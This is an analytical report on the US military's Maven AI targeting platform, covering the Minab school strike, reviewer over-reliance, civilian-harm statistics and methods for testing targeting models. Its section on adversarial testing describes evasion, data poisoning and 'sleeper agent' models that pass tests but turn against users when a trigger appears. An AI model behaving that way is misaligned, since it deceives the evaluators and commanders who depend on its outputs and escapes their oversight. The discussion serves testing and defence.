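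Some evidence suggests that Maven was closer to the second case. After the strike, Palantir added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. The company would have had little need to add this if Maven had already done it well. Still, a user could understandably expect a platform with so much data to compare an old label with a new photograph.

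The normal practice Albergotti describes may explain why nobody made that comparison. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would send the target for a computer-vision check, which compares old and new images pixel by pixel. The software would therefore look for changes only after a person had become suspicious. If some reviewers were relying on the software to alert them, neither they nor the software would start the check. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested one.

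Reviewers can also mistake a colleague's lack of objection for a check. Suppose three reviewers each examine fresh evidence and catch 70 per cent of outdated entries. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 outdated entries in 100 get past all three. But if the second and third reviewers only confirm that the entry matches the database, 30 in 100 get through, the same as with one reviewer. The Patriot posts that agreed on a false missile track in 2003 had the same problem. This problem could also explain how staff reviewed the Minab building several times without anyone correcting its label.

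The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Guard and other state institutions, though it also took local children. Some parents were Guard officers, so a search of phone or personnel records could well have connected the building with them. That connection would have been real and could have made the label look even more reliable, but it would not have made the school a lawful target.

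### "Humans, not AI" and "over-reliance on AI"

These two verdicts can be reconciled because they explain different parts of the failure. The school came to be on the target list because people left an old label in a database and put a correction where planners wouldn't see it. Misplaced confidence in Maven may explain why it was still on the list on the morning of the strike. An essay reposted by the Palestina Komitee blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

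The best evidence for the human explanation is that US forces had made much the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA wrongly took the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and ordered the strike, which killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". Someone with the time and the duty to check the address could have prevented either strike without better software.

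Maven may still have made such a check less likely. Defense One (2026) argued in March that the platform moves a target from proposal to selection faster than people can validate the steps. Slow work also involves some accidental checking. An analyst who spends an hour assembling a target file by hand has to open the photographs, and may notice a football pitch without looking for one. Software that assembles the file in minutes removes that check, and people who were unaware of it will not notice its loss. This is a plausible account of what happened at Minab, but no published evidence shows how the staff spent their time on this target.

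The accounts do seem to conflict about how the site became a target. Albergotti's sources said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed site like this one would have come from the old list. Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended it. Both could be right if Maven took the entry from the old list and ranked it among the day's targets. In that case, the recommendation would have added no evidence that the building was military, but an officer who saw the building near the top of the ranking might have thought the software had found such evidence.

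The more extreme versions of each verdict look wrong. If the account of the inquiry is accurate, some of the March coverage was wrong to imply that AI was irrelevant. There is also no evidence that an AI system mistook children for soldiers or ordered the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but nobody has seriously claimed otherwise, and the dispute is about what that person had checked.

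It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven, because a staff with slower tools might have looked at the building again or might simply have struck it later. Records of who opened the imagery, what training had told users about Maven's warnings, and whether Central Command began *target vetting*, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, would do much to settle the question. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether it took place. Until the Pentagon publishes such records, some caution about all the leaks is sensible, because officials who favour AI have a reason to blame old databases and officers who approved the target have a reason to blame the software.

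The staff cuts are a third explanation, and they fit Crootof's view of the institution. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A civilian-harm specialist would have had a duty to ask who else used the block, whatever the label or Maven indicated. Even so, a team of ten might have missed the error, because US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, over 100 for each team member.

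### What changed afterwards, and what did not

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to the process and strengthened the rules for refreshing a planned target before anyone authorizes a strike.

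These changes address the mistake at Minab fairly directly. The school had a website, a listing and a painted playground, and a program that searched for such things would probably have found it. The warning would also no longer depend on a reviewer first becoming suspicious.

Maven still cannot correct MIDB, the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the target from today's list, the old label stays in MIDB until someone changes it. Another command, or the same one a year later, could then receive the same wrong entry. Fixing this would require linked databases, a working replacement for MIDB, and people whose job is to keep the entries current.

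Public information also protects some civilian sites better than others. A school that has existed for ten years leaves many public traces, while a warehouse where families took shelter last week may leave none. An enemy who knows that the software looks for signs of civilian use can fake them, for example by painting a playground outside a depot. Analysts would then need time and another source to decide which signs to believe.

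The new function could also encourage the reliance that helped cause the strike. In February, some staff trusted Maven to warn them about outdated entries, which it apparently could not do. Now that it can, they have more reason to trust it, but how much more depends on how many outdated entries it catches, and there seems to be no public figure for that. If it catches few and officers check less because they rely on it, more outdated entries could get through than before.

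Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. The changes to Maven at least begin to address that. Lewis was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results after a strike, because without those checks a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The reported changes all apply before launch, so they would not reveal a similar strike in a place where no journalists or researchers were counting the dead.

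## Speed, the number of targets and civilian harm

The staff who could have rechecked the Minab school had many other targets to deal with that day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Less than 100 hours into the war, Admiral Cooper put the total at nearly 2,000, Israel National News reported, which means the pace had dropped to about 300 a day after the first day. It later rose again to roughly 500 a day, judging by Cooper's figure of 5,500 on 11 March.

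Airwars compared the public claims of several campaigns. It found that the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in Iran in 100 hours than the US-led coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

It is harder to say how much of this speed came from software. Caine credited months, and in some cases years, of planning, and the first wave alone had more than 100 aircraft. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. No public count of US strikes in Iran comes near 5,000 in a day, so something else probably limited the pace by then, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time officers took to approve each strike.

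### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, claims that a cell of 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023.

Probasco doesn't define "performance". General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, assessed its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the comparison probably concerns speed or output more than wrong identifications. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, which had no civilians living nearby. The soldiers did notice that changing weather had made one algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. A small cell can therefore catch a failing model, at least when the engineers are close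 at hand.

### How much time each target gets

A hypothetical cell of 20 people working a 12-hour shift has 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes, or 14.4 for each of 1,000 targets. That is much longer than the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in Gaza, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone spends the whole shift checking targets. If two people have to check each target, each person has about seven minutes for it. If half the targets arrive within two hours, the cell has only 4.8 person-minutes for each of those. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the same 20 people would have 72 person-seconds for each decision.

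Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on what the analyst has to find out. An analyst can probably compare a box marked "launcher" with the image behind it in a minute or two, but finding out who now uses a building may take hours, because the analyst has to look for recent images, business listings and reports from people nearby.

Much of this work can happen before the war starts, so dividing the minutes in a day by the number of targets can underestimate the time spent on each one. The first day's targets in Iran included hundreds that staff had planned in advance. But early preparation can't account for later changes. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites three people familiar with US vetting who said that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. Planners had also added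 hundreds of locations in the last few weeks. Another person said the volume could have overwhelmed the intelligence analysts at Central Command.

A force could staff that last check. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of fresh work in the final 48 hours before a strike, the check would take 2,000 person-hours, which 84 people on 12-hour shifts could supply. Adding them to the 20 would make a cell of 104, still about a twentieth of the size of the one in 2003. High tempo therefore doesn't rule out careful checking unless the force treats the smaller staff as the main benefit of the software and keeps only the 20.

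Little is known about how US forces used the time they saved. Manson told GZERO Media that the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Cooper and Stanley describe the hours saved as time for better decisions. Neither side has published a log of how many minutes analysts spent on a target, although software that routes every approval could presumably record this.

### Errors that get past the reviewers

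The expected number of wrong targets that survive review is

errors = *N* × *e* × *m*

where *N* is the number of targets, *e* is the machine's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that reviewers miss. With 1,000 targets and an error rate of 10 per cent, the software produces 100 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 20 get through. If they catch 20 per cent, 80 do.

A faster tempo can raise both the number of targets and the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and a staff reviewing 100 targets a day catches 80 per cent of the errors, so two get through. Software then raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, and the same staff, now rushed, catches only 20 per cent of the errors. Eighty now get through, which is forty times as many errors for ten times as many targets. To bring that number back to two without slowing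 down, engineers would have to cut the machine's error rate from 10 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If the reviewers could keep catching 80 per cent, an error rate of 1 per cent would be enough.

The formula overstates how well the human check works when reviewers and software use the same data. It is accurate only if *m* applies to the errors that the software makes in the field. A force is more likely to measure *m* in an exercise, with mistakes that a careful reviewer can see, such as a lorry marked as a launcher. If a record wrongly lists a building as a headquarters, the software will recommend the building as a target, and a reviewer who opens the same record will find that it supports the recommendation.

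In the hypothetical case below, 40 of the 100 errors come from outdated records that the reviewers also use.

| Source of the error | Errors in 1,000 targets | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread an image | 60 | 80% | 12 |
| A shared record is out of date | 40 | 5% | 38 |
| All errors | 100 | 50% | 50 |

An exercise that planted only misread images would measure a catch rate of 80 per cent and predict 20 errors instead of 50. Giving reviewers more time with the same record would hardly help. A smaller group of reviewers with a new photograph might catch more errors.

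US targeting has this weakness because the people who nominate a target and the people who vet it can both rely on the same database error, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

The formula also counts only wrong targets, so it leaves out civilians killed near a correct one. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing metres from a parked car when a US strike hit it in Iraq in February 2024. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Even if the car was a lawful target, a reviewer who confirmed only the car would have overlooked him.

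### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the first public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven was introduced. Manson's book dates the introduction of Maven's computer vision in Somalia to December 2017, so Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there to compare the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike in the table.

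| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. This part is less certain because the share of strikes that harmed civilians is based on about 9 cases before and just over 30 after, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

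Shabibi names several other changes that could explain the rise. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* dates the designation to March 2017. Before then, US forces could generally strike suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if those people were judged a threat to the United States, but afterwards they could strike anyone they deemed a member.

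The campaign had also intensified before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number, in a January 2018 report archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Maven was present in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

The looser rules already applied for about nine months of Shabibi's "before" period. A better test would compare those nine months with the nine months after December 2017, because the rules would be similar in both. The numbers would be even smaller, though.

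It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in the "after" period. By Manson's account, the first analysts to try it in Somalia soon stopped. The models improved, and developers had trained them on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain was less of a problem there than elsewhere. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage, according to Lawfare. If the analysts ignored most detections, the software can't have caused or prevented many deaths.

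A US military inquiry blamed the errors in at least one strike in the later period on faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a Special Operations strike cell, according to the Mail & Guardian. US Africa Command had announced in April 2018 that the strike killed "five terrorists" and no civilians, but its investigating officer later found that the dead included a woman and a child.

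The counts depend on the standard of evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older archived page, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign, counting those confirmed by US forces or reported by at least two credible sources. The deaths in Shabibi's two periods alone add up to at least 104, so Airwars must have added or reassessed cases since then, or used a wider standard. US forces had accepted five deaths.

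The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven increased civilian harm, and Shabibi says it is almost impossible to draw significant conclusions from the available cases. But it counts against a strong version of the commanders' case, that adopting the software is enough to make a campaign safer for civilians, because any gain in accuracy in Somalia was too small to offset the looser rules and the extra strikes.

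### The car at Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, and human observers missed their vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

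Barakat told his story to the US broadcaster NPR in 2019, but Maven's role became public only this year, in Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but has not released the results.

Maven correctly detected the vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat a vehicle near the raid as hostile, because a computer-vision label cannot show that it is. A model with a higher detection rate would have found the car too. The ability that let an early model spot a person hiding in bushes can protect soldiers from an ambush, but it can also expose a passing labourer to a missile. The outcome depends on what the commander does to identify the people after the alert, and a raid may leave very little time for that.

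If the military is right that the men were a threat, the case would instead be a success for the software. The unreleased review might settle this if it records what the commander knew about the occupants beyond Maven's detection of a vehicle.

### What people get wrong without the software

A fair assessment of Maven should also count the mistakes people make without it. US forces struck the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, before Project Maven existed. The 2021 Kabul strike killed ten civilians, though officials first said it had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. Crootof attributes both strikes to confirmation bias. Both happened on days with fewer than a thousand strikes, so a slower tempo doesn't guarantee that targets are identified correctly.

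It is uncertain whether the targeting in the Kabul case was done without algorithmic support. According to Lawfare, Maven had reached at least eight sites in Afghanistan by 2018, although nobody appears to have reported that it contributed to the strike.

Software might have helped in both cases, for example by checking a location against a list of hospitals or by showing the crew evidence that didn't fit their theory. It could also have made matters worse by marking the car as suspicious and giving the crew another reason to believe their theory.

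Better identification has a limited effect on total harm. If misidentification causes half of all incidents of civilian harm, as it did in Afghanistan, even software that prevented every misidentification would only halve the incidents for a given number of strikes. If the force then struck 2.4 times as often, as happened in Somalia, incidents would still rise by 20 per cent. A force can therefore lose the benefit of greater accuracy by attacking more, which is the practical side of the argument about restraint.

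Other software could address the remaining half, in which the force identifies the target correctly but harms people near it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organization CNA, proposes a program that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew if more people appear. Such a program might have detected al-Rawi near the car. But it would depend on the same kind of detection that fails in bad weather, and someone would need the authority and time to stop the strike.

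Supporters of Maven make the broader claim that it helps protect civilians. Probasco describes the older, manual process as prone to error at each step, from collecting data to matching munitions with targets, and software can remove some copying mistakes. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no figures. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the Iran campaign the "most-precise aerial operation in history". A weapon is precise if it lands where the crew aimed it, so a precise campaign can still often hit the wrong buildings.

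### What data would allow a fair comparison

The first requirement is a record of which strikes used the software. The military could not say whether it had used AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi, although Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify targets for that night's strikes. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that they don't cover the technology used to choose targets.

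A useful record would include which component contributed and at what step, because a strike in which Maven found the target differs from one in which it only suggested an aircraft. It would also include the type of target, the rules in force, whether staff had planned the strike in advance, how long reviewers spent on it and what sources they opened. It would cover the targets reviewers rejected too, since preventing bad strikes is the main benefit their work could have.

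Analysts could then compare similar strikes with and without the software. The best opportunity was probably during Maven's gradual rollout, when some units had it and others did not yet. If civilian harm per strike fell more in the units that received it, under the same rules and in the same phase of the fighting, the commanders would have good evidence for their claim. Analysts would need to compare the total number of strikes separately, because more strikes can cause more deaths even if harm per strike falls.

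This would take far more strikes than Somalia provides. A study would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 harmful strike in 7 to 1 in 10. The Iran war has enough strikes but lacks a comparison group, since Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Changes in the rules would again confound a comparison with earlier wars. Hegseth said US forces were fighting in Iran with "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement". Within the Iran campaign, analysts could still compare targets that reviewers had checked against fresh evidence with targets they had not, which would at least measure the value of the check.

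The outcome data also need an independent source, because official counts can be low or late. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Two such strikes would add more deaths than Shabibi's Somalia figures contain in total, so a study should report the number of strikes that harmed civilians as well as the number of people killed.

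The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to collect such data. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the department set up in 2023. The center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help nine people work through a large backlog, but if it uses the same records as the targeting staff, it may repeat their mistake of relying on an outdated label.

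## How the systems are tested and what the tests can show

If nobody reliably counts wrong strikes after a campaign, a force has to find its software's errors in tests beforehand. The Pentagon has two main guides to this testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of systems that use AI, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done while engineers are still building the system.

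The division between developmental and operational testing is much older than machine learning. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, attributes much of the service's capability and safety to 75 years of rigorous testing. It describes developmental tests as checking that an aircraft meets its specification and flies safely, and operational tests as examining how crews would fight with it. That sequence suits an aircraft that stays much the same for years, but a targeting model may change several times a year and may face untested conditions on the first day of a war.

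### Pictures the model has not seen

Testing a target recognition model starts with pictures that its developers kept out of training. The manual describes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so both can compare scores. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It should represent realistic operations and include faulty inputs and scenes unlike those in training.

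The secrecy matters because developers who know the test pictures may tune the model to them, even without meaning to. Reported scores still leak some information, so each time developers retrain in response to one, the model fits the secret set a little better. The set therefore needs a steady supply of new pictures, and the manual provides for it to grow over time.

Overall accuracy is not very informative when targets are rare, so testers usually report recall and precision. *Recall*, also called the detection rate, is the share of real targets that the system detects. *Precision* is the share of alerts that correspond to real targets.

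Precision depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only 15 per cent of alerts pointed to real launchers, even in familiar conditions. If half the vehicles in the test pictures were launchers, the same model would have a precision of 95 per cent, and its supplier could honestly advertise that figure.

Developers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in a single figure, the F1 score:

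F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. A commander whose troops are within range of the launchers would want the first, but the second is much safer for drawing up a strike list in a town. The guidebook makes testers responsible for asking the units which kind of error matters more and for checking that developers trained the model accordingly.

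Test pictures can resemble the training pictures too closely, but the guidebook also warns against using pictures that are too different, because a model's failure on them may show nothing useful about its limits. Researchers are still working out how to measure the similarity between two sets of pictures, so deciding whether a test set resembles the next war depends largely on expert judgement.

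### Snow, steep angles and dirty lenses

A stress test changes the conditions on purpose, ideally one at a time. Testers might photograph the same launcher with the same sensor from the side, at a slant and from overhead. The Air Force trial that General Simpson described changed several conditions at once, so engineers could not tell from the result what to fix.

Engineers who test a missile can use physics to predict how it will perform in conditions between those they tested. If it flies 100 kilometres in still air and 90 into a strong wind, its range into a light wind will be somewhere in between. They can't rely on this with a vision model, because a small change in the picture can cause a large change in the output. The guidebook says a dirty camera lens can be enough to cause trouble. It also reports that the Pentagon's AI office considers current test methods "insufficient" for AI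 components, because they assume that a few test points predict the rest.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Four kinds of weather, three sensors, four angles and five kinds of camouflage make 240. In *combinatorial testing*, which the manual endorses, testers choose trials so that selected combinations all occur. As few as 20 well-chosen trials would cover every pair of conditions here, such as snow with each angle and each angle with each sensor. This is an efficient way to find out that snow and a steep angle together cause problems, but it can't show how often they do, and it may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

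Simulation can supply thousands of further cases, and the Pentagon needs it because safety, secrecy, cost and logistics limit live testing, as DOT&E noted in its report for 2025. But simulated snow may lack some texture of real snow that affects the model's output even though people ignore it. Testers can compare the simulation with live trials where they have them, but the guidebook acknowledges that this can't validate the simulation in conditions with no live trials, which are often the conditions that made it necessary.

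### Trying to make the model fail

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy. The manual's list of attacks includes *evasion*, which means misleading the model with deceptive inputs, and *data poisoning*, which means tampering with its training data. Evasion can be simple. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance system. To test a launcher detector, testers might give a dozen soldiers paint, netting, plywood and a week to find out what fools it.

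The results should be interpreted differently from those of a stress test. The team kept the tricks that worked, so hiding the launcher successfully in 40 of its last 50 attempts doesn't mean that the model will miss 80 per cent of launchers in war. If the team never succeeds, the test shows only that these people failed in a week, and an enemy may have months. The most useful result is a list of successful tricks and what each one requires. A trick that requires a tin of paint is a more urgent problem than one that requires access to the supplier's servers.

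Poisoning is harder to detect. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with to behave normally in tests but work against their users when a trigger appears. They cite research in which such behaviour survived standard safety measures, including adversarial testing. If the trigger were a certain mark on a lorry's roof, testing the model on a million pictures without the mark would not expose the tampering. Protection then depends less on testing than on controlling who can alter the model and its training data.

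### Connecting the model to everything else

A platform can give bad advice even when each of its parts has passed its own test. Suppose a detection passes through a vision model, a fusion program, a database match and a language model that writes the summary. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, if their errors are independent, and if any one error makes the summary wrong, then the summary is right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

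Integration tests run the parts together to find such problems. Testers can delay a data feed by an hour, cut it off, or replace one model with a newer version, then see whether the other parts still work and whether the screen shows the change. The guidebook recommends tracking versions because retraining one component can disrupt another that relied on its old outputs. Central Command had 179 data sources in 2024. Testers can't try every combination of that many, so they have to start with the feeds that can put a target on the list.

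The records in a target database need testing as much as the models do. Testers could plant 100 outdated entries in a copy of the database and count how many the platform flags. They could also enter a correction in one database and check whether it reaches planners who use another. If the first test had been run before February 2026, Central Command's staff would have learned whether Maven warned them about outdated entries, as some of them apparently believed it did. The second test might have exposed the gap that kept an analyst's note about the Minab school out of the official database.

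### Real users and real operations

Operational testing covers the crew as well as the software. The manual tells testers to examine whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it is outside the conditions it can handle, and whether they recognize unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These are the right questions about over-trust, but the manual leaves each programme to work out how to measure the answers. Scores for the software alone are a poor substitute. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A slightly less accurate model could be more useful to a crew if its mistakes were easier to see.

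Testing should continue once the system is in use, because the enemy and the weather change. The manual requires programmes to define in advance what will trigger a retest. It also requires testers to support timely detection of changes in the incoming data and ways of returning to an earlier version if the current one does not work as intended. A common way to detect such changes is to compare recent inputs with the training data, but this can miss good decoys and outdated records.

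To catch those, someone has to establish what the targets really were. A force could pick 50 approved targets at random each day and have a separate team recheck them with fresh evidence before the strike. If 2 per cent of targets are normally wrong, the team would find four or more wrong ones on only about one day in 55. If the rate jumped to 10 per cent, it would find at least four on three days out of four, assuming its checks are reliable. Stopping to investigate whenever the team finds four or more would usually catch the change within a day or two, with few false alarms. US forces don't seem to have had anything like this in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

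### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the software passes every trial. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, for large *n*, approximately

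*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. The trials can't show that the rate is zero, and showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. Over a campaign of 13,000 targets, a failure rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 130 wrong recommendations.

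The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but in test data they often aren't. Three hundred frames of video may show only 30 launchers, ten times each. If the model gets either all ten frames of a launcher right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in clear weather and 30 in snow, the evidence about snow comes from 30 trials. A commander in a winter campaign should read the report as "below 10 per cent", even if the summary page gives a lower figure. To support "below 1 per cent" separately for each of the 240 combinations of weather, sensor, angle and camouflage, testers would need 72,000 clean trials. Nobody will run that many with real vehicles, so commanders will always rely partly on judgement about which untested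 conditions resemble the tested ones.

### New versions and unlimited questions

The results of those 300 trials apply to one version of the software. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that forces must get used to updates within "hours and days, not months and years." A team that runs 20 realistic trials a day needs 15 days to complete 300. If the supplier updates the model every week, each version will be replaced before the team finishes testing it.

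Earlier test results still have some value after an update. Testers can rerun old cases automatically and check that mistakes the developers fixed have not returned. They should also compare the errors case by case, because the score can stay the same even when many of the errors are different. Suppose the old and new versions each misread 50 pictures out of 1,000, but only 20 of these are the same. Both versions score 95 per cent, but crews using the new one face 30 errors they have never encountered.

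Past test results are an even weaker guide to how language models will perform, because testers cannot list everything users might ask. Testers can at least list the kinds of weather and camouflage a vision model will face, but an officer can put the same question to a chatbot in hundreds of ways, attach any document and get a different answer the second time. Long answers are also hard to mark. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, there is about a one in five chance that the answer contains an error.

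The Pentagon's manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until methods for testing it mature, and the Pentagon's guidebook leaves it to later editions. As written, the manual's rules would apply to Maven's vision models but not to the assistants that summarize those models' detections.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, in which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. These figures are a poor guide to how often Maven's assistants err, because the questions test what a model remembers, whereas an analyst can give an assistant the reports it needs. The wide range is more informative, since it suggests that a general score for a language model is of little use and that testers should examine one narrow job at a time. If an assistant only extracts dates and coordinates from reports in a fixed format, testers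 can check it on several hundred real reports drawn at random, and the 3/*n* rule applies again. The results no longer apply once users start asking the assistant where the enemy will go next.

### Testing the crew and the software together

A test of a crew working with the software has to include wrong advice, because advice that is always right can't show whether the crew checks it. Testers therefore plant errors and count how many the crew catches. They also need to test the crew alone and the software alone. Otherwise, a poor team result might be due to hard pictures, and a good one might mean only that the software is accurate.

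A month-long exercise would be the best way to study how habits form, but a shorter trial can answer a narrower question, such as whether a heavier workload makes crews miss more wrong recommendations. Suppose 16 crews each work two four-hour shifts with the software. They receive 100 recommendations on the light shift and 400 on the heavy one. One in ten is wrong because of a misread image, a decoy or an outdated record. Half the crews begin with the heavy shift, so that practice doesn't favour either workload.

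Each crew also judges comparable sets of cases at both workloads using only the images and records. Testers rotate the cases so that each appears about as often with the software's recommendations as without them. Testers can score the software alone without running a shift, because they already know which of its recommendations are wrong.

For every condition, the testers record the share of wrong targets approved, the share of real ones rejected and the time per case. If crews with the software approve 30 of every 100 wrong targets, and crews without it approve 15 on the same cases, the software has led crews into 15 errors they would otherwise have avoided. It may also have raised the share of real launchers they approve, for example from 70 to 90 per cent. A commander has to weigh the added errors against the gain in real launchers approved, and the answer will differ between an empty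 desert and a town. If crews did worse with the software on both measures, speed would be the only reason to use it.

The number of crews needed depends on how small an effect the army wants to detect. The table gives the numbers needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Fall in the share of errors caught | Planted errors per workload, if independent | Allowing for differences between crews | Crews, with ten errors each |
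|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 82 | 156 | 16 |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 | 559 | 56 |
| From 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 2,079 | 208 |

The third column includes an adjustment because some crews perform better than others, so ten results from one crew carry less information than one result from each of ten crews. The multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors per crew and *r* measures how alike a crew's results are. With ten errors and a modest *r* of 0.1, it is 1.9. Sixteen crews are therefore enough to detect a large fall, and the heavy shifts include more errors than the minimum. To answer the question separately for misread images, decoys and outdated records, the army would need about three times as many crews.

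Crews who expect planted errors may look harder than they otherwise would. A test error rate of one recommendation in ten may also be far higher than a good system's. At a more realistic rate of one in a hundred, each crew would have to work ten light shifts to encounter ten errors. Airport security services avoid some of these problems by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners see during ordinary work. A targeting cell could do the same in training. In a live operation, it would need a very reliable way to remove the false target before anyone could strike it.

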